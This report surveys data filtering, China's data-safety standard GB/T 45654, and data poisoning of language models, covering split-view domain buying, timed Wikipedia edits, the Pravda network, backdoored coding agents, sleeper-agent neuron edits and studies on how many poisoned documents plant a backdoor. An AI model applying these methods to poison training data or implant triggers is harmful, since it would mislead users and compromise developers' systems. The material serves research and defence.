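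In a newer experiment, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford sought to reduce this damage by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* uses medicine as a harmless example of knowledge to remove. They report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for a 1.8-billion-parameter model, which means roughly that the filtered model did no better in medicine than an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The filtered model kept its abilities in related fields, and token filtering consistently beat document filtering. Such a filter could in principle remove the medical part of a forum post and keep the rest.

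These experiments used models far smaller than today's leading systems and tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions. They show that a developer can remove factual knowledge in a chosen field, but they provide less evidence about whether a filter can make a model polite.

### When toxic text helps

Li and colleagues found that some toxic text can make a model easier to correct. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, then added 4chan text in steps of 5 per cent, up to 25 per cent. Keeping the amount of clean text constant meant that any harm would come from the 4chan text rather than from a reduction in clean text.

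Their explanation concerns the way a model stores concepts. Inside a network, a concept often corresponds to a direction in a space of many numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and an adjustment to one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i,

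where each v is a direction of length one. The result is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 patterns in four dimensions, some overlap was unavoidable: the largest could not be below √(8/44), or about 0.43. When the researchers gave the model more examples of a rare pattern, its entanglement fell towards the average for the others. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen more of it should store it more separately, and a developer can then suppress it with less damage.

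Li and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation and with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. They used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and measured general ability by the loss on ordinary web text. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Training data and correction | Toxicity (0–100) | Loss on ordinary text |
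|---|---|---|
| Clean, no correction | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| Clean, preference optimisation | 38.86 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, no correction | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan, preference optimisation | 27.45 | 2.73 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan text ended up less toxic than the clean model did with strong steering, and it lost less of its general ability. Steering became less effective again when 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers showed only a small benefit, from 39.27 to 37.62.

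In the same table, without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was the more toxic one. This is the main objection, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the steering off. Li and colleagues also used only about 20 to 26 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards, and they say that developers should find the right proportion for themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative way to reconcile the two sets of results. They suggest that a filter can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, because it comes from a small number of documents. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no such knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many sources. When they tested another group's models, those trained on data filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist later tampering better than those trained on unfiltered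 data. Their explanation fits the evidence so far.

None of this justifies keeping images of child abuse, because possessing them is a crime in many countries and harms the people they show, regardless of how the images affect a model.

### China's numerical limits

GB/T 45654, from the Standardization Administration of China, combines limits on sources with filtering and sampling. A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. Before collecting from a source, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. The company must sample again after collection and apply the same limit.

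The company must then filter all of the data, with keywords, classifiers, human checks or other methods. An appendix, marked as reference material, describes how an assessor can test the result:

- People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must pass.
- Software inspects at least 10 per cent of each type, and at least 98 per cent must pass.
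- The keyword library has at least 10,000 entries and the company updates it weekly. It includes at least 200 for each of eight political and criminal risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination.

The company must also use several sources for each language and type of data. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

A random sample of 4,000 items is large enough to estimate how common a frequent fault is. If 4 per cent of a collection is bad, the sample will usually give a figure within about 0.6 percentage points of that. But 4 per cent of a collection the size of Olmo 3's is about 155 million documents. A random sample is also nearly useless for finding rare material. If abuse images were as common as the matched links in LAION-5B, a check of 4,000 items would have about a 1 in 650 chance of including at least one. Hash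 lists are better for finding such images, but the standard does not specifically require them.

The machine check has a different weakness because it uses keywords and classifiers, the same tools that companies use to filter. If an assessor runs the company's own classifier, the check will tend to miss the same content the company missed.

Whether a source passes also depends on how it is defined. If a company treated all of Common Crawl as one open dataset, the 4.1 per cent toxic share in *Towards Safer Pretraining* would be below the 5 per cent limit, even though many individual websites in it would exceed that limit. The same share would narrowly fail the later human check. This is only an illustration, because the Chinese list of risks covers much more than toxicity.

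### What counts as improper

That list has 31 types of risk in five groups. The first eight are listed as violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and "false and harmful information". Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.

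Those 29 types apply to the checks on sources. The other two types, seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply to a model's output in demanding uses such as medical information. A wrong drug dose on a forum therefore counts against the forum only if the checker treats it as harmful false information or a danger to health, and a harmless factual error does not count.

The regulator says the standard is needed because generative AI is now widely used and has brought many new security risks, which call for a common baseline. The standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. On this view, a chatbot that answers millions of people resembles a publisher or broadcaster, and its operator should be held responsible for political harm as well as obscenity. The standard also supports the filing procedure for such services, and officials who review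 many of them need a shared list.

Critics call part of this censorship, as the Georgetown translators did with the draft annotation standard. The wording of GB/T 45654 supports that criticism. It makes no exception for accuracy, journalism or scholarship, so a true report of official corruption could count as harming the national image. Developers can check a file's hash against a list, but they have to guess how an official would judge an article, so it is safer for them to remove it.

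The regulator also limits how often a model may refuse to answer. In tests set out in the appendix, a model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of legitimate questions, which must include questions about China's political system, beliefs and history. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot silent on politics. But the answers must also avoid the 31 risks, so companies have more incentive to produce acceptable answers than to allow open discussion.

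Developers elsewhere also remove lawful material, including pornography, slurs and weapons research, and often publish little about how they chose it. The disagreement is therefore over who decides what to remove, whether anyone can challenge those decisions, and whether they protect people or a government. Because the definition of "improper" differs by country, a Chinese and an American company could each report that 98 per cent of their data passed, yet have removed very different pages.

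If O'Brien and colleagues are right about knowledge and tendencies, the effects of political filtering may last longer than those of filtering for rudeness. Reports of a particular protest, like descriptions of a laboratory method, are precise and appear on relatively few pages. A model trained without them might contain no record of the protest, and someone who downloaded it would have to supply the reports, through a search tool or further training, before it could answer questions about them.

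## How poisoned samples get into training data

To poison a model, someone has to put text or images where its developer will collect them. Much of the early research assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could do so, one of which cost $60.

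Each route into the data gives an attacker control over different things at different times.

| Route | What the attacker controls | When the attacker has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a lapsed web address | The image at that address, but not its caption in the dataset | After the dataset's makers list the address and before a developer downloads from it |
| Editing a public page | One version of the page, often for only a few minutes | Just before a scheduled copy |
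| Publishing in bulk | The wording of many pages or comments | Before a crawler visits |
| Sharing a dataset or model | The examples and, for a model, the whole training process | Before a developer downloads it |
| Using a chatbot | Prompts and ratings | Before the company chooses conversations for training |

### Web addresses that change hands

LAION-5B and similar datasets contain links instead of images, so a developer may download an image years after the dataset's makers saw it. If the website's owner stops paying for the domain name in the meantime, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address.

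Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the makers and users of the dataset see different things at the same address. They found that 0.71 per cent of the about 408 million images in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the dataset, roughly 41,000 images, for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and when it was released in August 2022, domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images were already for sale for a total of less than $1,000.

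The team bought some of the expired domains, returned an error message to everyone who requested an image, and counted the requests. They recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for real attackers by searching two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed, and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements.

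Dataset makers can prevent this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, so that developers can reject any file that has changed. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after the team warned their maintainers. But this check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

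### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and offers regular snapshots of all its articles instead. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false drug dose added at a random time would probably be gone before the next snapshot. But Carlini and colleagues noticed that the snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order on a published schedule. An attacker could therefore add the false dose just before the program copied the article, and the error would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon corrected the live page.

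The researchers estimated the risk from 18 months of past edits, without making any themselves. About 32 per cent of reversals in that period took more than an hour. On these figures, an attacker could have placed malicious edits in 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would lower the real figure, though an attacker could also try the same article several times.

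Most other languages were easier to attack, mainly because the program copies a smaller encyclopedia faster and at more predictable times. The median was 8.2 per cent and the highest 25.3 per cent. This matters more than it would in English because datasets in other languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia. One remedy is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. In English, volunteers undo about 50 per cent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day.

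### Text written for crawlers

An attacker who publishes enough text does not need to know which pages a developer will use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a way to do this through other people's websites. Automated accounts post comments on many sites, and crawlers save the comments along with the pages. The method resembles a propaganda campaign, but it targets crawlers instead of human readers. A site's owner may still delete the comments, and a developer's filter may remove them.

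Developers limit the effect of volume when they remove duplicates. A network that publishes the same article on a hundred sites would lose most of its copies at this step.

In languages with little text online, a single kind of publisher can supply much of the training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much text from state media, a category that ranges from the BBC to Russia's RT, appears in web data for language models. The share reached 17.8 per cent in Uyghur. This shows how little competition a poisoner would face in such a language, although most of the state media text is not data poisoning, because these outlets write mainly for people. Zhang (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that the effects of poisoned pre-training data can also persist after later training on clean data.

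### Training and retrieval

A false page can also affect a chatbot's answer without entering the training data, if the chatbot finds it in a web search while answering. This is called retrieval, and news reports often confuse it with training.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who wrote a made-up web page about hot-dog-eating contests among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. They had almost certainly just looked the page up, because a day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a large model on it and release the result. The blog nevertheless presents this as poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has a similar error in its headline, which refers to training data although the company it quotes was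 describing "retrieved data".

Retrieval is also the quickest way for advertisers to influence chatbots' answers. Chinese media have reported since 2025 on firms that charge businesses to fill the web with favourable articles for chatbots to find, a trade known as generative engine optimisation. A crawler may later collect the same articles, so one campaign can affect both retrieval and training.

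If a chatbot has retrieved a false page, its operator can block the site and the next answer will improve, but if the model learned the falsehood in training, the developer has to retrain or correct the model. Asking the same question with web search turned off helps to distinguish the two cases. The date of the claim can also help, because a model cannot have learned a claim that first appeared after its training data were collected.

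### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites produce nothing original but collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, a tactic since called "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

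The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, disputes the figure and its explanation. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that warned users about a claim as repeating it.

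The study's own test, in April 2025, put 13 questions to four chatbots several times from two countries. Of 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. Nearly all the citations were in answers to questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The study therefore attributes the results to "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources, and reports little evidence of grooming.

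The paper's criticism of the 33 per cent figure is more convincing than its alternative explanation. A network trying to influence chatbots would be most successful on topics nobody else had written about, so finding its pages on those topics does not rule out an attempt to influence them. The paper also acknowledges that someone can create a data void on purpose.

Later audits disagree widely, largely because they asked different questions:

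- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52 per cent refuted them, according to InternetUA's report on the study (2026). Demos also warned of "RAG poisoning", its term for planting false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to retrieve.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, concentrated on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers each.
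- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, studied 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election for a NATO research centre. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time.

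These results are compatible. Users who ask ordinary questions about the war will rarely get propaganda, but they are much more likely to get it if they ask in Russian or about an obscure rumour. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they asked too few models too few questions.

None of these figures measures an effect on training. The Latvian study attributes the differences it found mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, and notes that citations of hostile sources did not rise before the election. The Harvard study and GDI also explain their results by what chatbots find when they search. Showing that the network had changed a model would require testing the model without web search and, ideally, comparing it with a version trained without the network's pages.

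Some developers already filter their training data without such proof. *TildeOpen LLM* removed every domain under EU sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda sites, and filtered the remaining Russian text by topic. Blocking the domains is easy, but because the Pravda network copies its material from elsewhere, much of the same text may remain on other sites.

### Poisoning as protest

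Some people poison data openly to resist AI companies. In January, Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported on Poison Fountain, a project reportedly started by people who work in AI. The project asks website owners to add links to pages of incorrect or harmful information, so that crawlers will follow the links and save the pages. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has changed any model, because they don't know which pages a developer kept.

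Artists have a more limited tool, Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It slightly changes an image's pixels. People see nearly the same picture, but an image generator trained on enough altered pictures learns to connect a word with the wrong thing, such as "dog" with a cat. The researchers demonstrated this on models they had trained themselves.

Protesters have two main arguments. The first is that crawling is unfair, because crawlers copy people's work without payment and raise sites' hosting bills by downloading the same pages again and again. If copying without permission brings in bad data, companies have a reason to pay for good data or at least to crawl more carefully. The second argument, made by the organisers of Poison Fountain, is that AI threatens humanity and people should therefore try to damage it. Critics reply that some bad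 pages will not make large developers give up. Supporters answer that even a delay is worth having, and that poisoning makes data more expensive to clean.

The fairness argument is stronger for Nightshade than for Poison Fountain. An artist who alters her own pictures mostly affects people who train on them without asking. False pages on the open web can reach anyone who uses a crawl, including the researchers and small developers who download Common Crawl's free archives. Large companies can afford better filters and licensed data, so the protest may hurt their weakest competitors most. If it succeeds, it also harms people outside the dispute, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about her medicine.

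Another weakness of the argument from danger is that planted errors do not necessarily make a model safer. The model may be just as capable in most respects but wrong in ways its developer does not know about, while people continue to rely on it.

### Shared datasets and models

Developers often fine-tune models on datasets published by strangers, or start from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes how attackers could use both to take over coding agents. A coding agent is a model connected to software that lets it read and change files and run commands on a user's computer. Most models learn to do this during post-training, the stage after pre-training. Poisoned examples at that stage, or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters), can lead the agent to run an attacker's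 commands.

A backdoor in an ordinary chatbot can only produce text, which a person may ignore, but a coding agent acts on its output, usually with the same access to the computer as its user. The trigger can be in a file that the agent reads during a harmless task, so the user does not have to type it.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor attack on two open-weight models with three coding tools. In their scenario, the attacker chooses the training data and method and publishes the finished model, but has no control over who downloads it or what they use it for. The backdoor worked in up to 96.2 per cent of attempts. Planting it made the models worse at ordinary programming, but a short period of reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. Some of the poisoned models scored higher than the originals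 on standard tests, which would encourage people to download them. Buyers therefore cannot use good test scores to judge whether a model is safe to run.

Attackers can also reach an agent's training data without publishing a dataset. Many developers let a strong model browse websites or use software, record what it does, and train a smaller model on the recordings. In an attack that *Malice in Agentland* calls "environment poisoning", the attacker plants material on a website that the strong model visits, and the model's reaction becomes a training example. The developer may trust the recordings because they made them, even though the attacker influenced the content.

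Attackers can also tamper with a model without touching its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that someone with a copy of a model could plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the backdoor, but Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the company had not seen anyone use the technique outside research.

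### User feedback

Companies that train on their users' conversations and ratings give every user a small influence over the next model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI, describes how a group could exploit this without access to the company's systems. Its members would get the chatbot to give answers with a particular political slant and rate them highly. If the company rewarded the model for high ratings, the slant could grow a little with each round of training.

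The attackers would have to guess whether the company used their conversations and how much weight it gave to ratings. On common questions, thousands of ordinary users could outvote them. On an obscure question, the company might have only a few dozen ratings, so the attackers would face less opposition.

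## What a small number of poisoned samples does to a model

Suppose a developer collects a clean dataset D and an attacker adds a small set of poisoned samples P. Write M(D) for the model that the clean data alone would have produced, and M(D + P) for the model the developer actually gets. In the most studied kind of attack, the attacker chooses P so that two things are true:

- When an input contains the trigger, M(D + P) usually shows a behaviour the attacker chose.
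- On all other inputs, M(D + P) does about as well as M(D) would have done.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the behaviour. Researchers check performance on inputs without the trigger using ordinary tests of ability.

Attackers can have aims other than the backdoor described above. They may want to teach the model a false claim, which needs no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject. They may also want to make the model worse at everything, or bias it so that it treats one group of people worse than others.

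For general degradation, what matters is the poison's share of the data, ε = P/(D + P). Training then minimises (1 − ε) × (loss on clean text) + ε × (loss on poison). Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage through perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly follows a power law:

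Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Simple theory predicts that damage grows with the poison's share raised to a power a, where a is 2, so ten times as much poison would do a hundred times the damage. This is because a fully trained clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where a small shift of size ε raises the loss by only about ε². In the experiments, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that the simple theory fails because of rare examples, which carry much of the useful information in language. For any positive a, the damage shrinks as the poison's share shrinks, so a few hundred poisoned pages among billions should have little effect on overall quality.

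### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had also assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the training data to create a backdoor. For example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of their data. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to write more poisoned documents for each new generation. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

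The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. UK AISI, the British government institute that took part, calls this the largest study of data poisoning to date in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

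The attack was meant to make models write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

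The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the data that was and how many documents of that length would make up 0.1 per cent of it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
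| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last, but the backdoor worked about equally well. It also took hold at similar points in training, especially with 500 poisoned documents. The extra runs with half and twice as much text gave similar results, which shows that the amount of clean data mattered little even when model size stayed the same.

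### Why a count matters more than a percentage

One person can write 250 documents, but an attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of the 33 trillion tokens used for the bigger DeepSeek-V4 model would have to place almost 20 million documents of this length. If 250 were still enough at that scale, which these studies did not test, they would make up one token in 79 million, and the attacker would not need to know the dataset's size. As Souly and colleagues point out, a growing dataset also gives attackers more places to put their text.

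A probable reason is that the trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so no clean page contradicts the poison the way correct sums contradict "2+2=5". Training on clean text can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because it changes the same parameters. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may partly offset this weakening.

On this reasoning, the number of poisoned samples should matter most for backdoors with rare triggers. Their share of the training data should matter more for a false belief about a familiar subject, because the clean data contain plenty of contrary evidence.

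### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

To vary the conditions using less compute, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pre-training with poisoned data. This time the trigger made the model switch to another language. They varied the poison from 0.1 to 5 per cent of the data by changing how often a batch contained poisoned samples and how many each poisoned batch contained. The attack's success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

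The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples when they made up a large part of each batch. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, and that packing many samples into one batch gives it fewer. In a separate test, they trained copies from three points in pre-training on only poisoned samples. After four batches, all three had learned the behaviour well, however much clean text they had already been trained on. But each batch held 1,024 samples, or about 4,000 in total. The figure of 250 comes from tests of one behaviour and one way of spreading the poisoned samples.

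The poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard tests. At first it sometimes reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger, but further clean training quickly corrected this. Poisoning early therefore helps an attacker, because later clean training makes the backdoor more precise and harder to notice.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples needed. For the language switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 80 per cent at every dataset size. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

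They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, with k poisoned samples among n in total:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ)

According to this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned samples to achieve the same success rate with a dataset of 100,000 samples as with one of 1,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a much bigger effect than the dataset's size. When the researchers raised it 16-fold, the number of poisoned samples required for an 80 per cent success rate fell from 90 to 20.

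### Harder behaviours

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that a model that writes gibberish is very different from one that steals data. Gibberish may be a nuisance, but anyone who sees it knows that something is wrong. Experiments from 2026 suggest that attacks that are more useful to an attacker also need more poisoned data.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion parameters to use a software tool secretly when it saw a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, which agrees with the 2025 result. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. Near that threshold, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the run's random starting conditions.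 Clean examples helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. Without enough of them, the model misbehaved so often that a tester could catch it without knowing the trigger.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pre-training data of agents that run commands on a user's computer, to make them run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero at all three model sizes. With 2,500, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts, even though the researchers counted a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked.

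A fixed count of poisoned documents did not predict these results well either. With the same rare trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rates were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs varied widely at higher doses too, so chance may explain much of the difference. Still, two of the three attacks barely worked, even with 200 times the well-known figure of 250 documents.

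*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data can strengthen a poisoning attack as well as dilute it. In its experiments, one model wrote the poisoned fine-tuning examples and another wrote the clean ones. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone did not learn the planted behaviour, but adding clean examples made the backdoor appear. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when none or all of them were. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

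These results support a narrower claim than the one in the 2025 paper's title. Adding clean data is a poor defence against a backdoor, but the amount of poisoned data needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and how the attacker writes the samples.

### Whether later training removes the poison

Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning and preference training would erase a behaviour that an attacker planted during pre-training. They used models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each pre-trained on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data in four ways and then trained the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots.

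| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | Result after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the private text in a prompt | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Survived |

The gibberish attack still worked when the researchers reduced the poison to 0.001 per cent of the training data, or one million tokens. That is only about 2.4 times the amount in the 250-document experiment.

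Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that further training weakened their language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned models on questions in German with answers in English, the reverse of the behaviour they had planted. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, and in Pythia the backdoor almost vanished. *Agentic Backdoors* cites this study as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but the study's results suggest the opposite.

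These results make sense if later training mainly removes behaviour that it directly opposes. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model obey them. The German questions also targeted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't write examples against it, and ordinary chatbot training never includes the string that triggers gibberish, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to that string differently.

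Training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor, though slowly. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean samples. In Pythia, the success rate declined gradually during further pre-training, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples.

Later training can even make a backdoor more effective. Hu and colleagues trained agents on data that was 0.1 per cent poison, or roughly 500,000 documents. One of the triggers was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. With this trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command for 30.2 per cent of prompts after pre-training and 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, because it learned to work as an agent only during fine-tuning. After preference training and reinforcement learning, the rate was 92.7 per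 cent, again allowing 32 attempts per prompt, and 50.9 per cent for a single attempt. A rare trigger hidden in other text was much less effective, at 10.5 per cent with 32 attempts.

The style of the poison made a large difference. Documents that stated the planted rule as fact produced the 92.7 per cent, while sample conversations that showed an agent following the rule produced only 3.2 per cent. The researchers think that later training easily overwrites an imitated response but leaves a learned "fact" intact. The more effective style is also harder to filter out, because ordinary prose is harder to spot than a fake conversation.

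### False medical beliefs

False beliefs are in some ways worse than backdoors, because they can affect users without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for one option in each of 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as which of two rivers is longer. After chatbot training, the models leaned towards the planted answer, even on questions with new wording. The test compared the models' probabilities for two prepared answers, so it shows a shift in belief but does not measure how often users would see the falsehood.

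Alber and colleagues studied the medical version of this attack in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to their medical centre, NYU Langone, they added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular open training dataset. Corrupting 0.001 per cent of the data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers, and standard medical tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. TechSpot reports that the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

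The evidence for an effect at the lowest dose is modest. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, gives a p-value of 0.038 for the increase of about 5 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 26 experiments. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They kept the percentage of poisoned data fixed, so 20 times as many tokens require 20 times as many articles. This is probably the safer assumption for false beliefs, because a larger dataset also contains more correct medical information. Even if the number of articles must grow with the dataset, the attack is cheap, and a person who wants chatbots to give the wrong dose of a heart medicine only needs to choose one that few other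 pages cover.

### The Ministry of State Security's figures

On 5 August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned that polluted training data threatened AI safety. Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, reports the warning's most quoted figure, that harmful outputs rise by 11.2 per cent if 0.01 per cent of the training text is false. Three days later, Science and Technology Daily (2025) repeated the figure and added that 0.001 per cent false text raises harmful outputs by 7.2 per cent. Neither article names the research behind these figures.

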